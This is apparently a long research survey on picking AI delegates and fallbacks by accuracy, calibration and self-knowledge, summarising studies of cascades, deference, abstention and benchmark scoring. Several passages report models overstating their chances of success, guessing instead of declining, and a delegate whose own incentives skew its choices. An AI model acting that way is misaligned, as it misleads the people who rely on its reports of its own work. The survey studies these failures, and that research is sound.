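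| Correlation | Fallback's accuracy on B's errors | Delegate A with fallback | Delegate B with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 80.0% | 75.7% |

B's gain from the fallback shrinks in proportion to the correlation, and A overtakes B at a correlation of about 0.3. B still spots its own errors just as well, but the fallback corrects fewer of them. An orchestrator that knows only the fallback's average accuracy would overlook this. With A and a correlation of 0.4, it would hand over so many of A's right answers that accuracy would be 79.8%, slightly worse than never using the fallback.

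In practice, a cascade can gain very little when its models fail on the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied systems that check texts against marking criteria. The first stage was a cheap "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The fallback was a language model that cost 16 to 357 times as much. On most of the sets with graded criteria, the decision models' confidence was a useful guide to which of their answers were wrong, so the cascade should have worked well. Yet the best cascade beat the strongest single judge by only 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight.

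A cascade can beat its own fallback only through answers that the first stage keeps and gets right but the fallback would have gotten wrong, and there were few of these. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive language models made the same errors. The second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was already the strongest judge on six of the nine sets of texts, so a cascade could add little.

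In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), confidence-based cascades beat their strongest member by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three types of task. They also beat the much larger GPT-6-sol on those types, at no more than 3.3% of its estimated cost. But these results use the best hand-over rate tested for each type, and that rate varied. On a fourth type, the best policy was to hand nothing over, and on a fifth the cascade gained only 0.7 points. An orchestrator therefore can't use one switch point for every type of task.

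These results suggest choosing the delegate and fallback as a pair. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that an orchestrator combining several models' answers should pick the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a group of weaker but more varied models can do better. The theorem describes each model only by its accuracy and its correlations with the others. It therefore doesn't rule out B's win with an independent fallback, because that win comes from B's confidence in individual answers.

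An orchestrator choosing among three or more models has to count directly how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, notes that no selection rule can succeed on a task that every model fails, and proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how common such tasks are. For example, if three models each fail half the time and every pair's failures are independent, all three might fail together on a quarter of tasks, or never.

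### Does the more efficient model win?

In their survey, Liu and colleagues compare two models with the same calibration error, one better at the task and the other with a higher M-ratio, which measures self-knowledge relative to skill. They argue that the second would do better at selective prediction despite its lower accuracy, a claim that seems to favour B more generally.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the measure of confidence. Gemma-2, which has a high M-ratio, was right on 60.0% of all questions, while Mistral, which has a low one, was right on 42.7%. On the half of the questions where each was most confident, Gemma-2 was right 77.4% of the time and Mistral 70.7%. Because Gemma-2 was also more accurate overall, this isn't a case of a less accurate model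 winning.

The confusion comes from *d*′, which the survey treats as a measure of task performance. In Cacioli's experiment, *d*′ measures how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Mistral had the highest *d*′ and the lowest accuracy. The full results, with the last two columns calculated from Cacioli's accuracy figures for each quarter of the confidence ranking, contradict the claim about M-ratio:

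| Model | Accuracy | M-ratio | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident half | Accuracy on most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 1.05 | 0.75 | 77.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 79.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3-Base | 42.8% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 68.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral | 42.7% | 0.85 | 0.86 | 70.7% | 88.2% |

Mistral and Llama-3-Base are almost equally accurate, and Mistral wins in the last two columns despite its lower M-ratio. Llama-3-Instruct beats Gemma-2 despite being less accurate and having a lower M-ratio. In both cases the winner has the higher AUROC.

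The M-ratio is a poor guide here because it is a proportion. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes it as the share of the available information that a model's confidence uses. A model with a high ratio can therefore have less informative confidence than a model with a lower ratio but more information available. The paper also notes that researchers now dispute the long-held view that the ratio is independent of skill at the task.

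A less accurate model can still do better at selective prediction if its discrimination is sufficiently better and the orchestrator accepts few enough answers. Mistral is less accurate than Gemma-2 on the most confident half of questions but more accurate on the most confident quarter. In our example, B's accepted answers are more accurate than A's as long as the orchestrator accepts no more than about 82% of each model's answers. If it accepts half, 96% of B's accepted answers are correct, compared with 86% of A's.

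### Letting the delegate decide for itself

So far the orchestrator has read the delegate's confidence and made the decision. It could instead let the delegate decide whether to answer, or whether to issue a refund. Philosophers have studied when it is rational to hand over decisions.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare it to giving someone power of attorney. You defer to an expert, on their account, if you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own for any decision at all. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

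E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is your own expectation. If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours must become at least that high. The same holds in reverse for low estimates.

When *X* is whether the delegate's answer is right, total trust requires that at least 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence or more are right, and likewise for every other threshold. The first version of Delegate B, which reported 95% when right and 90% when wrong, fails this test because it gave every answer with at least 90% confidence but only 80% were right. The orchestrator could still use B's confidence by relabelling it, but it shouldn't let B act on the raw numbers.

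An underconfident delegate can still be worth delegating to. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of someone who is 50% sure of rain and will be offered, at an unknown price, a bet that pays $1 if it rains. An adviser always forecasts either 60% or 40%, but it always rains when the forecast is 60% and never when it is 40%. If the price is $0.90, the adviser will refuse the bet even when rain is certain, but the person would have refused it too. Whatever the price, letting the adviser decide is never worse than deciding alone, and at some prices it is better.

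Total trust is very demanding because it covers every possible decision. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues extend this to AI delegates, distinguishing universal delegation from delegating one class of problem. They show that universal delegation requires total trust even if the delegate shares your goals, and that it requires nearly identical preferences if the delegate might not share them. To delegate one class of problem, you need only expect delegation to give better results on the problems likely to come up.

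A delegate's goals matter as well as its knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob gets a hint that rules out one of the two values not in the box. If he shared her goals, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob also gains 4 or loses 3, with equal probability, whenever he opens a box. This distorts his choices, and he earns her an average of only 1.92 over the twelve cases the paper lists, so Alice should decide for herself. A delegate rewarded in training for always giving an answer could be in Bob's position, with good information about its limits and a reason to ignore it.

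### One score for accuracy and self-knowledge

Herrmann and colleagues compare delegates on one class of problem by adding up the losses from each delegate's wrong choices, weighted by how likely each choice is to arise. This kind of score is closely related to the proper scoring rules introduced earlier.

Suppose a delegate gives probability *q* to the statement that the shop stores prices in cents, and the orchestrator acts on the statement if *q* is at least *t*. Let acting on a false statement cost *t* and failing to act on a true one cost 1 − *t*, which makes *t* the right threshold. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely to come up, the average cost is

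(1 − *q*)²/2 if the statement is true, and *q*²/2 if it is false.

Weighting all thresholds equally gives half the Brier score. Giving more weight to some thresholds produces other proper scoring rules. An orchestrator that handles payments could put most of the weight near 99%, while one that writes drafts could put it near 50%. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) connects such scores to total trust by extending an earlier result about estimates of single quantities to scores that cover all the quantities together.

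A score like this rewards both accuracy and self-knowledge. The delegate has to know the answer to justify moving *q* close to 0 or 1, and it has to know its limits to avoid doing so when it is wrong.

If *q* is instead the delegate's confidence in its own answer, the score needs another term. A delegate that is always wrong and always reports 0% has a perfect Brier score but is useless without a fallback. The orchestrator has to include the value of the right answers. With a fallback that fails independently, the formula from Li and Steyvers rearranges to

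combined accuracy = *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*c* − cost of wrong choices,

where keeping a wrong answer costs *c* and handing over a right one costs 1 − *c*. The first two terms give the accuracy the orchestrator would reach if it knew exactly which answers were wrong. With the 70% fallback, this ceiling is 94% for A and 91% for B. But wrong choices about when to use the fallback cost 13.4 points with A and 6.7 with B, which is why B wins.

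The orchestrator can then average each delegate's results over the fallbacks it expects to have. If half its tasks have a 50% fallback and half have a 70% one, it should choose B, which averages 81.2% against A's 80.3%. If three quarters have the 50% fallback and the rest have the 70% one, it should choose A, which averages 80.2% against B's 79.6%.

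## Whether a model knows its limits better than an outsider does

If a question is hard for every language model, a delegate that reports low confidence on it gives a useful warning, but any other model could have given the same one. An orchestrator that chooses a delegate for its self-knowledge needs that delegate's confidence to contain information about its own chances on the task that an outsider reading the same material doesn't have.

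In the earlier example with a 70% fallback, combined accuracy was 84.3% with Delegate B and 80.6% with Delegate A, which is more accurate on its own but has weaker discrimination. If an outside model could judge A's answers as well as B judges its own, the same formula would give A 88.3%. Even an outsider with an AUROC of 0.80 would bring A level with B. B's self-knowledge is therefore a reason to choose B only if nobody else can judge A's answers nearly as well.

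### Early evidence for self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. On questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the options roughly matched how often those options were right. The researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. P(IK) also changed with the material supplied alongside a question. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came first.

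P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same design trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other did (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). They also trained both models to predict each model's results. For one model's results, the model itself predicted better than the other did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. For the other's, the two tied. So P(IK) reflected some knowledge particular to each model, but most of what it measured was common to both.

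*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models had a larger advantage over outsiders on a different kind of question. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers without writing the answers out, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples barely helped the second model. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old.

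This is good evidence that a model can have information about itself that an outsider can't learn from examples. But a model can predict its answer without knowing whether the answer is right, because correctness depends on facts outside the model. The advantage also disappeared on some harder predictions. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which would work for a single word but not for a whole page. A delegated job can take a hundred steps. In the refund case, the reader could have foreseen its mistake only by simulating its search and noticing that it would open an outdated module.

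Later work with mostly smaller models found that a model has little or no advantage over an outsider. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The outsider predicted as well as the model itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports an advantage for one pair of models on one task but no consistent pattern. In that study, the explaining model's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

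### Twenty models with a shared sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested the assumption behind choosing delegates by self-report. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge which questions it in particular can answer, without attempting them and beyond what models know in common. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

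The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD), exam questions (MMLU-Pro), legal reasoning (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and the harder Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode), with 421 to 1,000 questions each. The researchers asked each model for a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer a question, and had it attempt the question separately. SQuAD normally supplies a passage containing the answer, so they withheld the passage and asked whether the model could answer without it. On every benchmark except LegalBench, they also asked models that had succeeded with full information whether they could have succeeded with less information.

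Ordinary correlation is misleading here because some models say yes much more readily than others. Suppose one model says yes to 90 questions out of 100 and another says yes to 50, all among those 90. The two may agree completely about which questions are harder and differ only in how sure they must be before saying yes, yet the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33. Tetrachoric correlation instead estimates the correlation between the models' hidden levels of confidence. It assumes that these levels follow a bell curve and that each model has its own threshold for saying yes. In this example the estimate is 1, because whenever the models disagree, the first is the one that says yes.

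Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models, then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden scales that could explain the correlations. For comparison, they shuffled each model's answers among the questions, keeping its number of yeses the same. One scale stood out clearly from the shuffled data on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, and two did on LegalBench. The main scale on SQuAD explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. On these factual and legal tasks, the models largely ranked questions by difficulty in the same way and differed mainly in their thresholds. The mathematics and programming results violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

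A model's threshold also tended to carry over between benchmarks, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. An orchestrator that gave each task to the delegate reporting the most confidence would therefore often pick the one with the lowest threshold.

### Whether the more confident model does better

One shared scale of difficulty leaves almost half the variation on SQuAD unexplained, and the rest could be private knowledge or noise. Moran and Whiting separated these using a test called pairwise calibration. For each question, they compared the difference in two models' confidence with the difference in their results. If Claude predicts success and Gemini predicts failure, Claude should do better. Both models face the same question, so a shared sense of its difficulty doesn't help predict which one will do better.

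They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two differences always move together and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Even these small values come partly from differences in overall ability. A model that predicts it will fail every question, and does, will look well calibrated when compared with any capable model, even though its predictions don't distinguish one question from another. When the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

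A further comparison shows that the models' confidence carried some information about success, but almost all of it was common to the models and couldn't help an orchestrator choose between them. The researchers kept each model's verdicts paired with its results but shuffled the pairs across questions, separately for each model. This preserves how well each model's confidence predicts its own success while removing anything the models share. Tau was then much higher than in the real data, except on MATH.

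On MATH, the signal came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. Their median tau was 0.129, while pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it first and based their verdict on the attempt. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. The distinction might not matter to an orchestrator, but a delegate would be doing the task just so the orchestrator could decide whether to assign it. The orchestrator also still couldn't use confidence to choose between two reasoning models.

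### Information missing from the verdict

To get a finer measure than a single yes or no, Moran and Whiting asked representative models the same question 20 times, with settings that made their answers vary, and used the share of yeses as each model's confidence. They compared this with the average of single verdicts from all the models, and with a simple classifier that used surface features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict. These features included length, hedges such as "maybe" and corrections such as "wait". The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting the model's success.

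| Benchmark | Model | Model's own 20 verdicts | Verdicts of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

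The classifier beat the models' own verdicts on three of the six benchmarks (LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro). The models' reasoning evidently contained signs of error that their verdicts didn't reflect. But the classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers to other questions on the same benchmark, feedback the models didn't get. On LegalBench, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 using only features of the question. The result is therefore partly a reason to keep records of how well models have answered similar questions.

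The consensus needed no training, and it predicted a model's success better than the model's own 20 verdicts did in six of the seven rows and nearly tied with them in the other. If a model had substantial private knowledge of its limits, averaging in 19 other models' opinions of themselves should have made the prediction worse.

The study has limits that matter for an orchestrator. The pairwise test used one yes-or-no answer per question at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output vary least. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes, which the test records as a tie. Asking 20 times recovers some of that difference, but the study did this only for individual models, not for the comparison between pairs. Some benchmark questions are also ambiguous, and withholding passages probably made more of them ambiguous. Most importantly, the main test asked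 for a judgement before the attempt, and a delegate that has just spent an hour in the code could know more about its work than it could have predicted.

### Estimates after the work

The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues with coding agents, described earlier, suggests that seeing the finished work doesn't necessarily help. The 100 repairs were a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines across four files. The agents that estimated the chance of success could read the code but not change it. When reviewing finished patches, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better, but Gemini's averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks.

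Of the prompts tested, the one that told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate produced better calibration than any other. Compared with simply asking whether the patch was correct, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed had added a single line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%.

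For GPT, the new instructions lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, and discrimination didn't improve. Platt scaling, which needs no second review, corrected GPT's calibration far better. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for bad patches, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. These gains could be due to chance, since the sample had 100 tasks and Gemini solved only 22 of them. Looking for bugs also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

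Agreement among models was much less useful here than in Moran and Whiting's study. Before starting work, all three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. All three were overconfident, so an orchestrator that relied on their agreement would usually have been wrong. With the bug-finding instructions, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

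Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT had an AUROC of 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's, while Gemini had 0.57 on its own and 0.55 on GPT's. The sample is too small to establish that models judge their own patches better than another model does. The design also can't show what a model learned from writing a patch, because it had no memory of writing it when it reviewed it.

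In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 software repairs and estimate their own chance of success after every use of a tool, then again after submitting. All of them were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it, which could explain this kind of result.

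The other experiments by Barkan and colleagues offer more support for self-knowledge. Before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks, most models predicted better than chance which ones they would solve, though all overestimated how many. In another experiment, a model could accept or decline each of nine successive programming contracts, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model would succeed on about half, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

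The models that earned more had mainly become more cautious and were only slightly better at telling which tasks they would fail. Their decisions to accept or decline tasks were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Barkan and colleagues provide evidence that models know something about what they can do, but the experiments did not compare the models' forecasts with an outsider's. A forecast based only on how hard a task looks would also beat chance.

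Experience of the task helped more in a setting with visible results. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models control an agent in simulated rooms, and sometimes made its actions fail or undid its earlier work. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the task progressed, probably partly because the agent saw the room after each action, whereas the reviewers in the coding study couldn't see the test results. But the models increasingly overestimated how much they had completed, and often didn't notice that an earlier step had been undone. For example, an agent told to put a key on a table might not notice that it had dropped the key on the way.

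### Outsiders with a record of past results

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of exam questions. When the two models saw only the question, they were about equally good at predicting either model's success. When they also saw the answer, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%. If that is right, an orchestrator would get a better judgment of a finished answer from the stronger model, even when the weaker one wrote it.

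They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. The table compares the AUROC of this shared predictor with those of the target model's stated confidence and of a Qwen3-8B trained only on the target's record.

| Model whose answers are judged | Its own stated confidence | Predictor trained on its record | Predictor trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|---|
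| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The shared predictor scores above 0.80, the level at which Delegate A would match Delegate B in the example, even when it assesses a model three times its size. This favours choosing the accurate delegate and having an outsider judge its answers. But the method needs a lot of graded data. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 graded answers from each model, and exam questions are far easier to grade than long jobs.

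*Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) predicts coding agents' success on tasks that no agent has yet tried. It adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that, in its simplest form, makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. The paper estimates a new task's difficulty from features such as its description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. An orchestrator would have the description and the code, but usually not the solution.

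In the simple form of this theory, success depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, so the more able agent has the better chance on every task, whatever either agent reports. Self-knowledge can therefore change which delegate an orchestrator should pick only to the extent that delegates are good at different things.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimated how much models differ on nine tests of behaviour, including how often a model gives in to pushback or breaks a rule. It covered models up to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. On the test of ability, only about 4% of the reliable variation across subjects was specific to one model, because the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects. After reading the exact questions, a model made predictions that correlated 0.43 with its own results, while the average of the other models' results correlated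 0.83 with them. An orchestrator could therefore learn more about a new delegate's weak subjects from other models' results than from asking the delegate.

Models also predicted their own behaviour poorly where it was more distinctive. On two tests of whether agents break policies, most of the variation was specific to each model, but self-predictions correlated only 0.11 and 0.22 with behaviour. The models saw only the opening of each interaction, so these low correlations may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long conversation. Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model its own past results and gave the same record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4. Across the tests where both sets of predictions were available, the analyst's were better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

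### Private knowledge inside the model

The strongest evidence that models have private knowledge of their limits comes from their internal activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or a different model's on the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But on factual questions, any two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so signs that one model knew the answer also predicted well whether the other did.

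The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than an outsider's did. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for four models on one trivia set, averaged across the layers of the network. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that a model has private access to whether it has retrieved a stored fact. There was no such advantage in mathematics, where difficulty depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

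This test probably overstates how much private knowledge would add in ordinary use. A probe on an outsider's activations learns partly from signs of the outsider's own success, and on these questions the outsider succeeds exactly when the target fails. Still, the choice between two models affects whether the answer is right only on these questions, so even a small advantage on them is worth having.

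Ashuach and colleagues' findings are compatible with Moran and Whiting's if models contain some private information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. An orchestrator that runs open models on its own hardware could read that information with a probe. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes such a probe for coding agents. It averages the activations at each action before the final submission and uses them to predict whether the task will succeed.

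An orchestrator without access to a delegate's activations can still test whether the delegate's stated confidence adds information. It can first predict the delegate's success on past tasks from task type and an outside model's estimate, then add the delegate's confidence and check whether predictions improve on tasks it had set aside. If they don't, the delegate's confidence is redundant, even if its AUROC is high on its own.

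An orchestrator may also misjudge its own ability relative to a delegate's. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents working on astronomy questions had access to a specialist model that was weaker than the one they ran on. They should have answered the questions themselves, but they rarely declined to use the specialist. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the agents never tested their own answers against the specialist's. Giving both models a small set of graded astronomy questions would have shown which one to use.

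## Whether models decline when they should, and whether training fixes it

A delegate can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain signs that the answer is wrong. The probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained detected such signs. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models similarly didn't decline unanswerable problems, even though they internally recognized whether a problem could be solved. An orchestrator that sees only a delegate's final message can't use these signs unless the delegate acts on them.

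The estimate itself can also be wrong, as it was for the overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. Training might therefore have to improve a model's estimates, its willingness to act on them, or both.

### Questions that call for something other than an answer

In their survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), Wen, Yao and colleagues trace the reasons for declining to the question, to the model's own knowledge and to human values, as when an answer would do harm. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, concentrated on questions that have no definite answer as asked. They combined 20 datasets covering several types, each of which could come up in the refund job:

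- Unknown answers: the orchestrator asks how many customers will return a shirt next March.
- Missing information: a brief asks for a refund function without saying whether refunds include the delivery charge.
- False premises: a brief says that the database stores prices in euros, when it stores them in cents.
- Subjective questions: the orchestrator asks which of two refund pages looks better.
- Outdated information: the delegate remembers the bank's payment interface as it was when its training ended.

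The best response varies. For example, a delegate should ask about the delivery charge but challenge the claim about euros. Confidence in its own work is little help to a delegate in spotting a false premise. The coder in the refund case could have been 99% sure, correctly, that its function did what the brief asked, and under Chow's rule it would have gone ahead. It needed to check the brief against the live code, which is a different skill from knowing which trivia questions it can answer.

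Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models and found that they often answered when they should have declined. Larger models were hardly any better. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current delegates, but the result for reasoning models still suggests that the way developers train models can teach them not to decline.

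### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a reason why models guess when they should decline. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Like a student taking an exam with no negative marking, a model scored this way should never leave a question blank.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40 and 68 on average if it guesses. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 36 on average (68 right minus 32 wrong), while declining still scores 60.

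In general, if a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*, a model with chance *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The table gives the expected score for answering. The model should decline wherever the figure is negative.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
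|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

This is Chow's rule again, because declining loses 1 point relative to a right answer and an error loses 1 + *k*, which gives the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state a threshold *t* and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), so that a model gets the best expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above *t* and declining otherwise. They want this change made in the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because adding a separate hallucination test would leave those benchmarks still rewarding guesses.

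Benchmarks affect a model only through its developers' choices, while training rewards affect it directly and often have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard way to train reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so declining earns the same reward as a wrong guess.

Their own experiment shows how bad a model's stated confidence can be after such training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Afterwards it was right 63.0% of the time, and its expected calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that was wrong 37% of the time and reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. On six other datasets it was right 53.9% of the time and both scores were 0.46, which fits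 the same pattern. Its AUROC was 0.50 in both settings, as it would be for a version of Delegate A that always claimed to be certain.

However, the training didn't destroy much self-knowledge, because the untrained model's AUROC was only 0.54. The researchers also asked this version for its confidence only during testing, so it had no practice at giving a number.

### How often leading models guess

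*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, which models answer once each, in their own words and without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

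The most widely quoted result is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). In the example with 100 tasks, Delegate A gets 85 right and flags none, while Delegate B gets 78 right and flags 25 as doubtful. If B declines the flagged tasks, it has 71 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 25 refusals, so its hallucination rate is 4/29, or 14%. A never declines, so its rate is 100%, although only 15% of its answers are wrong.

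The page also gives a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, as in the "Penalty of 1" column above. The net score equals accuracy minus the product of the hallucination rate and the share of questions not answered correctly, so any two of the three figures give the third. The table's last column and its figures marked "about" come from this calculation. The table combines data from that page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October.

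| Model (effort setting), v1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2 |

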